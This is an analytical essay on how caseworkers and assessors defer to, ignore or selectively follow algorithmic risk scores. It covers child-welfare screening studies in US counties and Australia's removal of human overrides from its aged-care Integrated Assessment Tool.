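Caseworkers can defer to a score, ignore it, or follow it only when they agree with it, and researchers have a name for each of these habits. Critics who say that scores displace judgement usually expect workers to defer.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool even when available information shows that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. A screener makes an error of omission by missing a dangerous case because the score is low, and an error of commission by sending an investigator because the score is high, despite good evidence that the child is safe.

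Algorithm aversion means disregarding a tool that would have improved the decision. People often lose trust in a tool after seeing it make a mistake, and some still prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the tool is more accurate.

Selective adherence means following the score only when it fits what the worker already thinks. A worker might accept high scores for families they already suspect and find reasons to doubt high scores for families they like. If those suspicions depend on race or class, decisions can become more unequal even though the tool applies the same formula to everyone. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

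An agency can't detect any of these habits by counting how often workers agree with the tool. Suppose screeners investigate 70 of 100 reports with high scores. They may have deferred to the scores, or they may have had good reasons to investigate those 70 families anyway. Disagreement is just as ambiguous, since a screener who sets a score aside may know something that wasn't in the model's data. Researchers therefore need evidence of what the screeners would have done with a different score, or with none.

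### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see what screeners did when the score was wrong. From August 2016, when the county introduced its screening tool, until December 2017, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could score a family without counting part of its record. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off.

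De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores that screeners should have seen. They studied 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate. Their results for displayed scores of 11 to 15 show the pattern most clearly:

| Displayed score | Share screened in | Share of investigated cases accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
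| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Screeners investigated families with understated scores about twice as often as families in the other group, even though the two groups had similar displayed scores. Investigators, who do not normally see the score, then accepted far more of the families with understated scores for services, which suggests that the screeners had noticed a real difference between the groups.

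Caseworkers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. In the 11 to 15 range, they investigated families with overstated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They investigated overstated cases less often only when the scores were among the highest.

The tool also put a "mandatory screen-in" label on reports with the highest removal scores, although a supervisor could override it. Staff investigated 66 percent of the reports with this label, and 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. The 57 percent is not clear evidence of automation bias, because many of those families may have needed a visit whatever their score. The nine-point difference is only modest evidence that staff recognised the mistakes.

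Staff still paid some attention to the tool. Of the reports that should have had the label according to the corrected scores, they investigated 58 percent before the county adopted the tool and 71 percent afterwards. The investigation rate for all reports stayed at around 45 percent. The tool therefore seems to have added about 13 investigations for every 100 reports that should have had the label, while staff still screened out 29. The fault kept the label off some of these reports, so the tool's effect might have been larger without it.

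De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff coped well because they could still open the family's records, which showed the history the tool had missed. The staff had also learned the job without a score. Newer staff may find it harder to notice a mistake. Cheng and Chouldechova's study of the same hotline found that junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

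If workers depart from a score, they may correct unfairness in the tool or add prejudices of their own. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions that Allegheny staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with those of an imaginary system that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county has never let the tool decide by itself. Their figures, which exclude reports where staff had no choice, also include the period before the tool:

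| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Workers with the tool produced less than half the gap that the tool would have produced alone. The gap that already existed fell only from 11.3 points to 9. The tool's gap was among its largest at the cut-off of 15, but workers had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

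Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021 to find out why staff disagreed with the tool. In one case, a judge had asked the agency to look into the family of a boy who was in custody. The family had been reported many times before and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to screen the report out because they thought an investigation would do no good while the boy was locked up. In another case, the tool recommended screening out a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The screener decided to override the tool because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

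Nine of the 13 staff thought that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. Black families in the county have more of this contact on average, so correcting for this error would narrow the racial gap even if workers never considered race. This explanation is plausible, but staff gave it three years after the decisions in the table, when they were using a later version of the tool. The county also disputes part of it, saying that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score.

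A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. Black and white children may differ in how much danger they face, and Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than workers did. Workers said, in effect, that they were deciding whether the child was in danger now, while the tool estimated the chance of events such as removal over two years.

The better evidence on the effect of adopting the tool comes from a longer comparison. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report that involved a Black child. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points after adoption, and by 3.1 points among reports with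 the same score.

The gap in removals within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, or almost half. To check whether some other change had caused this, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared these reports with allegations of abuse that the law requires the county to investigate, where the score could not affect screening. They got similar results. The comparison is valid only if the racial gaps in both kinds of report would have moved together without the score, an assumption that is reasonable but hard to prove.

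The racial gap narrowed mostly among high-risk reports. The county investigates most of these by default, so the default may have mattered more than the score itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that after the county adopted the score, staff investigated more of the highest-scoring reports about children of both races, but the rise was slightly sharper for white children. Part of the narrowing may therefore have come from investigating more white families. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that both groups gained because staff made fewer wrong decisions about each. But they judged decisions by whether children were later removed from their homes, so their argument depends on how well removal indicates harm.

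The Allegheny studies disagree on whether screen-in rates rose after the tool was adopted. Cheng and colleagues' figures show the rates for both races rising by around ten points, while De-Arteaga and colleagues found the overall rate steady. The studies counted and excluded reports differently, which is a good reason to be cautious about a change of two or three points in the racial gap. Vaithianathan also led the design of the tool, though this doesn't make the longer study wrong.

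### Explaining scores away in Douglas County

Eiermann and colleagues studied how caseworkers talk about scores, which statistics on decisions can't show. In Douglas County, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate, and the county agreed to film these meetings soon after it introduced its tool. They analysed transcripts from 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see scores, so teams saw scores for only some of the reports.

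The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history, read the new allegation and discussed what to do. They looked at the score only after that, and were supposed to consider it before finalizing the decision.

When a score matched what the team already thought, the caseworkers said it made sense and moved on. They mostly dismissed scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which might have helped, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

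Teams spent the most time on a score when it contradicted their decision, but they usually spent it looking for reasons the tool was wrong. Some of these reasons were good because they drew on relevant context the score had missed. In one case, caseworkers thought the score was too high because it reflected old allegations against one of the child's biological parents. The child did not stay overnight with that parent and was temporarily living with a new step-parent.

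Other reasons were weaker. One team screened out a report of suspected neglect that had a score of 19. A caseworker pointed out that the boy did not seem malnourished, had small pieces of soap, and had eventually got home from school that day. Those facts bear on whether the new report was serious, but they have little bearing on the family's history, which had produced the 19. Caseworkers also guessed at how the model worked. They assumed that parents' criminal records would raise a score, although the model did not include them.

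Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score it agreed with. This looks like selective adherence, although it need not have involved prejudice against any group. The model lacked information about the current allegation whatever the score, so if that was a reason to distrust a 19, it was also a reason to distrust a reassuring 2.

Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, the team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a report of sexual abuse involved a child who already had an open report, so the team saw no need for a second. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a joint investigation.

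The researchers also found no significant link between scores and decisions, but their sample was too small to rule out a large effect. In their regression, each extra point changed the log odds of an investigation by −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.06. Over the 19 points from the lowest score to the highest, the odds of an investigation could have fallen to about a sixth or risen threefold. The transcripts are much better evidence of how the teams reasoned than of how much the scores affected their decisions.

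The filming was part of a wider randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who also worked on the transcript study. *Better Together?* reports that the trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. Eiermann and colleagues add that teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Both decisions that changed in the transcripts also moved towards investigation. Workers may have been more afraid of missing a child in danger than of troubling a family needlessly.

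The trial could not show whether children ended up safer. The pandemic disrupted it, and the county randomly assigned the tool to teams each day rather than to families. A family reported twice could have a score the second time but not the first, which made it harder to compare families with and without scores.

### A trial with hospital records

A later trial in another Colorado county avoided this problem. *Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomised households, and a family stayed in the same group if it was reported again. For half the families, teams could see a score much like the one in Douglas County. They recorded looking at it in at least 73 percent of those cases, although they didn't have to.

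Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to compare the children's injuries. There were about 17 injury admissions per 100 children without the tool and about 13 with it, a fall of 21 percent. The p-value was 0.068, so if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about seven times in 100.

They also combined six measures, including injuries, emergency visits and exposure to drugs, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool (p = 0.046). They had registered the six measures in advance, but not this method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results, though some were less certain. They detected no effect on removals or new reports. Overall, the trial is encouraging evidence that the tool protected some children, but it needs repeating.

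The tool did not lead teams to investigate more families, or to investigate high-scoring children more often. Children could be safer even though teams weren't following the scores, because the tool could change which children they investigated at each score. Suppose a team has ten reports that all score 18 and can investigate three. With the tool, it still investigates 30 percent of them, but it chooses three children who are in greater danger than the three it would have chosen otherwise.

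Some evidence suggests that this happened. Among children whom the teams screened out, those screened with the tool later suffered less harm, although the difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6 percent when they didn't.

Grimon and Mills think the score let workers focus more on the current allegation and on what had changed. It summarized the family's history, which a team normally has to piece together from scattered records. The workers knew that the score left out the allegation, so it was clear what they had to add.

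To test this idea, the researchers searched the teams' notes. Teams with the tool were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Nearly all the benefit came from difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because nobody measured attention directly and someone who writes "prior" may be noting the history behind the score.

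For 11 percent of the children in the trial who should have had a score, workers looked for it but couldn't see it because of a temporary problem. Those children fared about the same as children in the group without the tool. This suggests that seeing a score mattered, and that being reminded to look for one was not enough.

### Comparing workers with the tool alone

If the score predicts harm, perhaps the agency should have let it decide. The law did not allow Grimon and Mills to test this, so they estimated what would have happened. They imagined a rule that investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest predicted risk, the same share that teams investigated, and applied it to the group without the tool. The difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened to a child after a different decision. They filled the gaps like this:

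| | Rule would investigate | Rule would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done no worse without an investigation |
| **Workers screened out** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right is generous to the rule, because the rule then never harms a child by cancelling an investigation. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of values for the benefit of an investigation. Even so, workers with the tool had better results than the rule unless an investigation did an implausibly large amount of good. This gives good reason to doubt that automation would have done much better. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial hasn't shown that workers with the tool beat the tool alone.

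A county could also keep its workers but require them to investigate children with the highest scores. In the group without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom workers screened out later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a compulsory investigation might have helped them. When workers could see the score, the children they screened out with a score of 20 suffered harm only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. Most of these children were not the ones in danger, so a compulsory rule would have added many investigations for little benefit.

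The estimates for particular groups are much less certain. Without the tool, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be under investigation than other children with similar risk, and with the tool this gap nearly disappeared. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income appeared to shrink by 50 to 80 percent, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how their software combined the estimates.

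A rule based only on the score would probably have been less equal in some respects than workers' decisions. Grimon and Mills estimate that it would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, without reducing harm to them any further. In the Allegheny comparison, workers' decisions also had a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced.

Vaithianathan and colleagues built the tool the trial tested, and the trial belongs to a research programme that she leads with Putnam-Hornstein. Neither is an author, and the use of hospital records makes it harder for anyone with an interest in the tool to influence the results. Still, much of the favourable evidence on child-welfare scores comes from this group and its partners, so a trial by independent researchers would be especially valuable.

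### Why the results differ

The two Colorado counties used similar models and both left decisions to teams, yet scores seem to have had little effect in one and helped in the other. The order of events may explain part of this:

| Place | When staff see the score | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | After the screener's recommendation, before the supervisor's decision | Supervisor, with a default to investigate the highest scores |
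| Douglas County | After the team has discussed the report and reached a first decision | Team |
| County in *Better Together?* | After the team has heard the allegation, before it deliberates | Team |

In Douglas County, teams saw the score after they had reached a decision, and people tend to defend their decisions when challenged. In the later trial, teams saw the score early enough for it to affect what they discussed. If the benefit does come from freeing workers' attention, showing the score at the end would lose most of it. Nobody has randomly varied when teams see the score, so other differences between the counties could explain the different results.

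A team that sees the score only after forming a view is less likely to be anchored by a wrong number, and the agency can record both the first view and the final decision. An agency that worries mainly about automation bias might prefer this order, which Douglas uses, while one that wants the score to guide the discussion might prefer to show the score earlier.

The studies also looked for different things. Eiermann and colleagues looked for teams that changed their minds after seeing a score. This would have made it hard to detect an effect like the one in the later trial, where the score may have led teams to ask better questions without anyone saying they had changed their mind. A weak link between scores and decisions doesn't prove that the tool had no influence, since Grimon and Mills found almost no such link in either of their groups.

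Group discussion can't explain why the Colorado results differ, because both counties used it. It may still help keep staff from deferring to the score, since one member of a team can notice what another has missed. Allegheny staff also consulted colleagues informally about difficult reports. In the later trial, larger teams had somewhat bigger gains in equality on some measures, but the county did not assign team sizes at random. The researchers also could not show that larger teams protected children better.

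What workers know probably matters more than their authority to override the score. The Colorado models leave out the current allegation, as Allegheny's first version did, so workers in both places had important information that the models lacked. In Allegheny they could also check the records behind the score. An experienced screener with both the allegation and the records is well placed to catch a mistake, but someone with only the score and a brief summary is not, however much authority they have.

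Even when a tool helps, the effect may not last. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limit, staff could see scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 records of children named in reports, they found small changes that faded after the first months. Teams with access to scores sent somewhat more low-risk families to a milder assessment instead of a formal investigation.

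This evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Once the tool was in use, morning teams investigated 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, and the researchers could not tell which earlier cases had gone to which kind of meeting. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the tool raised or lowered the investigation rate for low-risk families. The findings are a reason to keep checking a tool after its first year, but they don't reliably show what effect this one had.

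### Do advisory scores displace judgement?

On this evidence, an advisory score does not usually replace staff judgement by itself. Workers in Allegheny often caught scores that were too low, and teams in Douglas County disputed scores they disliked. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, reached a similar conclusion from in-depth interviews with social workers. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, which she calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and few deferred to it.

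In the Ada Lovelace Institute slides on this research, *Decision-Making in the Age of the Algorithm*, Snow reports that more than a third of practitioners ignored the tool, but she describes the study as small. Interviews may understate automation bias, because workers may not notice that they are deferring to the tool or may not want to admit it. The Allegheny study of wrong scores is therefore stronger evidence, since it relies on what staff did.

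In these studies, caseworkers seem to give scores too little weight at least as often as they give them too much. This is a problem for agencies as well as for the people who design or sell scores. A team that accepts a score only when it matches the team's own view gets reassurance but very little new information. If the score is also better than the team at predicting serious harm, children may be harmed because the team trusted its own judgement over the score.

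The rules for using a score can still change decisions a great deal. In Allegheny, decisions changed most clearly for high-scoring reports, where staff needed a supervisor's agreement to depart from the tool. A screener who investigates such a family may have used their own judgement and agreed with the score, or may have just wanted to avoid an argument with a manager, and the statistics look the same in both cases.

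The claim that scores displace judgement may also refer to a gradual change over many years. Most of these studies observed staff soon after a tool arrived, when many staff had already learned to assess families without one. They could recognise a wrong score partly because they knew how to read the records themselves. A screener who has always had a score may get less practice at this. In Allegheny, junior staff followed the score slightly more closely than experienced staff did, which is a small sign that the concern is worth testing. To test it, an agency could ask new staff to assess some reports before they see the score, then compare how well they and their experienced colleagues spot the dangerous cases.

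## Scores that staff may not overrule

Since 1 November 2025, home-care assessors in Australia and the delegates who sign the decisions have had to accept the funding level that the Integrated Assessment Tool produces for ongoing support at home. Staff in Allegheny County and Colorado, by contrast, could set a score aside and often did.

### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool's results at an earlier stage of testing, in 2022, officials told a Senate inquiry, according to The Medical Republic. Development had begun in 2020, and the 2022 testing took place in a "living lab" run under Flinders University, with actors playing older people. A national trial followed in 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments.

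The department hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to judge whether the trial data were good enough to build a classification system on. The firm's review, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing later released with other internal documents, mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments without deciding funding. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before letting it affect funding. The firm did not examine whether the tool would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. It described the possibility that a human would still make the decisions as an important limitation of its opinion.

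The review also found that fewer than 3 percent of participants completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, so there were at most about 660 results for each. Most participants probably did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors gave very few cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024. If they had the date right, the government had already made that decision when the department's May 2025 guidance told assessors that they could adjust the result. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that the department consulted neither providers nor consumer advocates before removing the override.

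The released emails show that officials were still working on the wording in October 2025. On 14 October, one sent a colleague "dot points on override". On 19 October, another warned that some draft instructions still raised "the authority issue", which apparently meant that the law gave staff no power to do what the instructions described. The department withheld much of the exchange, including passages that it said contained legal advice.

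Officials planned to publish the new assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the tool became binding, and to phone every assessment organisation with the news. They also prepared answers to likely questions, one of which began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Their answer was that assessors would still use their judgement when they completed the form.

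### What the assessor still decides

That answer is partly right. Assessors choose which of 11 clinically validated tests to use and decide how to record what they see and hear. The software then assesses, in order, what the person can do, how well their needs are already being met, and any "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others with similar abilities and support.

Suppose an assessor visits Joan, who is 84 and can't shower safely alone. Her daughter helps her every morning but will move to another city in two months. The assessor records the daughter's help on the form and notes the move in a free-text box because there is no field for it. Officials confirmed to the Senate inquiry that the algorithm does not use free text. Joan's funding level would therefore be based on help that is about to stop, and the assessor couldn't raise it.

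The officials said free text still mattered because assessors use it to write the support plan, which sets out the services a person could use. A good plan would help Joan spend her money well, but it could not make up for a level that was too low.

Officials also defended the role of the delegate, who they said provides "a point of check and balance". The delegate confirms that the entries accurately represent the person and that the assessor completed the form as the training requires. This can catch a wrong entry, although that may be harder in the roughly 24 percent of assessments done by phone, where nobody has seen the person's home. The delegate can do nothing about a case like Joan's, where every entry is correct but the rule doesn't fit her situation.

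An assessor also could not work out every result from the law. In an email of 19 October 2025, an official explained that the Aged Care Rules specify only the first two layers. The third layer consists of regression equations that the department's modellers estimated from data. The official thought the algorithm was still open to expert scrutiny and noted that the department had taken the same approach with its funding tool for residential care.

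The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the tool became binding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result, EconoTimes reported.

### The government's case

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, has defended the tool mainly as fair. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), a transcript from 4 June, he separated the "subjective" work of assessing a person from the "objective" application of the rules. He said that a trained human always does the assessment and that the rules have to be applied the same way for everyone.

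The department had some evidence that the old system was unequal. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate inquiry that people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved the highest of the four old funding levels in about 20 to 25 percent of cases nationally, but in as many as 60 percent in some jurisdictions. Some places may have had frailer applicants, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

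Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion that people had received under the old programme but not spent, which he took as a sign that assessors had sometimes given too much. This is weaker evidence than the regional gap, because people may also leave money unspent when they can't find a provider or are saving it for an emergency.

Money is still a serious reason to limit overrides. The assessor meets the person who wants a higher level but does not meet the people further back in the queue, who may wait longer if that person gets it. An assessor who raises every borderline client by one level out of kindness could harm those people. Applying the same rule to everyone protects them, as well as clients who are worse at arguing their case.

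But applying the same rule to everyone only guarantees that identical forms get identical results. If one assessor records that a man "needs some help" to dress and another would have recorded that he "needs a lot", the inconsistency has moved from the decision to the form. The critics quoted in Open Forum add that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that combining them compounds the errors. They also say that no study has examined how well the results predict the services people use or what happens to them. Errors can partly cancel out, so the critics may overstate the compounding. The lack of studies is more damaging, because the department removed the override without knowing how often the assessor would have been right.

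Rae also said that the median wait for an assessment had fallen to under a month, when some people had once waited ten months. Shorter waits benefit older people, but he offered no evidence that they came from forbidding overrides. According to ANAO, the government had also merged three assessment arrangements into one, which may explain the change. Forbidding overrides is unlikely to shorten the wait for an assessment, because an assessor who overrides a result has already done the assessment.

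The regional figures therefore justify a common rule and some control over departures from it, but they are weaker grounds for banning overrides. The department could instead have required a written reason for every override, compared override rates between regions, and checked a sample of cases where an assessor had raised the level.

### Reviews and complaints

The government's other safeguard is review. An older person, or a registered supporter such as a relative, can ask for a review within 28 days of receiving the decision. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. That is about ten times as many a month, though publicity and more assessments may account for some of the rise.

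| Result by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, result not given | 65 |
| Not yet finalised | 383 |
| **Total** | **989** |

Reviewers changed the decision in 132 of the 606 finalised cases (22 percent), or 59 percent of the cases where they either changed or affirmed it. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have had a bad result, so neither figure is the tool's error rate. Some changes may also have corrected an assessor's entry rather than the algorithm.

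In a second *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), on 2 July, Rae cited a different figure, saying that only half a percent of people had sought a review, out of 260,000 assessments between September and March. This is poor evidence that the other 99.5 percent got the right level. An 88-year-old whose letter says "level 3" may not know that an experienced assessor would have chosen level 5. The assessor would know, but the right to ask for a review belongs to the older person and their supporter. The period Rae chose also includes two months before the tool became binding.

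Providers and politicians collected individual cases. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). Its members earn more when clients have more funding, so it isn't neutral about what counts as wrong, and 150 cases would be a tiny share of the total. But the number of complaints doesn't show how many mistakes there were in either direction.

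The clearest failure involved motor neurone disease, which is rare and incurable and often progresses very fast. In March 2026, Scarr raised the case of one person with the disease in *Senate Speech*. A separate algorithm in the tool rates how urgently each person needs help, and staff can't override that rating either. Liao reports that the algorithm repeatedly gave too low an urgency rating to people who were deteriorating rapidly.

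On 3 June the government announced a temporary priority pathway for people with the disease. Rae said he was not satisfied with the way the tool set priorities and ordered a review within three months. A new rule made sense, because the same fact mattered in every such case and assessors should not have to argue it each time. But the rule came seven months after the tool became binding. If assessors had been able to override the tool, they could have acted on the first day, and the department would have learned much sooner from a record of those overrides which rule was missing.

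Critics often compare the tool to Robodebt, the scheme under which an earlier Australian government unlawfully demanded welfare repayments based on averaged income. In February 2026 an independent MP, Monique Ryan, asked Rae in Parliament whether his reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The comparison is unfair in one respect, since the law authorises the aged-care classification. It is fairer about secrecy. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that the department had failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt. The first was to tell people plainly how an automated system reached its result, let them challenge it, and publish the rules and code behind it. The second was to make a body responsible for checking such systems.

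### What the Senate and the Ombudsman wanted

The Senate voted on 2 July 2026 to restore the override, according to The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens co-sponsored the bill with the conservative Coalition and independent senator David Pocock, and the governing Labor Party opposed it. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result they believed understated a person's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to a new assessment if they thought the algorithm's result was wrong.

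Letting assessors override a score only to increase care makes sense if the main fear is that frail people will go without it. It would also push spending up, because an assessor who thought the score gave someone too much care could not reduce it, and nobody at the assessment would have a reason to complain.

*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that Rae, facing defeat in the Senate, promised the government's own form of human oversight. In his interview that day, he said he thought a delegate who was satisfied with the entries but believed the result had missed a complex set of needs could refer the case to the department's secretary. The secretary, the department's most senior official, would have some discretion over the outcome. Rae expected this to happen in very few cases and had not yet settled what would trigger a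 referral.

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. It recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process instead. It also cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

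The department has meanwhile let assessors reopen an assessment and amend it, which experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called a workaround. There are now several ways to challenge a result, and most of them leave the rule itself alone:

| Route | Who starts it | What can change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Delegate, within 42 days | A mistake in the assessment | In use |
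| Reopening the assessment | Assessor | The entries, but not the algorithm's final say | In use |
| Review | Older person or supporter, within 28 days | The decision, mainly where the assessment was wrong | In use |
| Escalation | Assessment organisation, under Rae's proposal | The result itself, at the secretary's discretion | Expected in January 2027 |
| Override bill | Assessor | A level or priority that is too low | Passed the Senate, but not in force when the Ombudsman reported |

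Reopening the form lets an assessor correct a mistake. But if the entries were right and the result still looks wrong, the assessor can only help the client by changing a true answer. The department would then have a false record and no sign that anyone had disagreed with the tool. Some American child-welfare workers changed answers in this way when their state made them follow a risk assessment.

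Escalation avoids that problem because the delegate can leave the entries alone, but it could easily become slow. At the pace Rae described, assessors complete about 10,000 assessments a week. If delegates referred even 1 percent of them, the secretary's office would receive about 100 cases a week. The existing review process takes 90 days. Rae said the new route would be much faster, but that depends on few people using it.

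The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, and expects to publish the findings in the first half of 2027. So the escalation route will probably begin before anyone outside the department has reported on how often the algorithm is wrong.

### An earlier case in Arkansas

The US state of Arkansas had a similar dispute a decade earlier. Its nurses used to assess disabled and older people at home and decide how many hours of help each should get. In 2016 the state gave this decision to an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a set number of hours. Nurses still asked the assessment questions but could no longer adjust the hours.

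Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), in The Verge, describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose help fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Lecher also reports that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people. The error came to light only after lawyers had taken the state to court. A nurse who knew Dobbs could see, without knowing how the software worked, that 32 hours was too few.

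A federal judge found that Arkansas's letters had not adequately explained to people why the state was cutting their hours. In a separate case, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017 because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. A state judge struck down the rule the next year for the same reason. None of these courts held that a human must be able to overrule an algorithm, so Arkansas could in principle have kept the same system if it had announced it properly and explained it better.

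### What makes an override real

Giving staff back the formal right to overrule a score may change very little. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a person's profile, but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. They may have agreed with nearly all the results, or changed people's answers before the software assigned a profile. Critics gave more worrying reasons: clerks had too little time, feared trouble with their supervisors, and assumed that the computer was objective.

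Workers therefore need at least the authority to override a score, as well as a button for doing it. Under Rae's proposal, an Australian delegate could only ask for an override, and a distant official who has never met the client would decide. Central decisions would let the secretary treat similar cases alike across the country, but the department could get some of that benefit by letting delegates decide and publishing anonymous examples afterwards.

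Workers also need to know what the result already takes into account. A delegate who thinks a woman with dementia has been given too low a level needs to know whether the tool left out her dementia or counted it but gave it little weight. If the tool counted it, raising the level might count it twice. Without the regression equations, or at least a plain list of the factors that affected the result, the delegate has to guess. Allegheny's screeners did better with wrong scores partly because they could open the records behind them.

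An assessment can already take three hours, so an assessor with another visit that afternoon may not write a careful two-page justification. A person with motor neurone disease may not be able to wait 90 days for a reviewer's answer.

Finally, staff must be able to override a score without being punished for it. The Australian tool still has an override button for short-term programmes and residential care, and anyone who uses it has to give a reason. In October 2025 the department planned to monitor overrides from the first day and to take up any that fell outside its guidance as part of "contract management". It promised to be supportive and educational at first. But it had awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that employ the assessors, and few managers would want to explain frequent overrides to such a large customer.

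Monitoring overrides is reasonable if the department also monitors decisions to accept a bad result. Otherwise, cautious workers learn that agreeing with the tool is always safe. Rae's forecast of a "very small number" of escalations could have a similar effect if managers treat it as a limit.

Officials could not tell the Senate inquiry how often delegates had challenged a result. The department could find out how much an override is needed without allowing any overrides. It could ask every assessor to record, before running the algorithm, which of the eight levels they would choose. After a year it would know how often assessors and the algorithm disagreed and in which kinds of case, and independent clinicians could examine a sample of the disagreements.

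### Green's objection to human oversight

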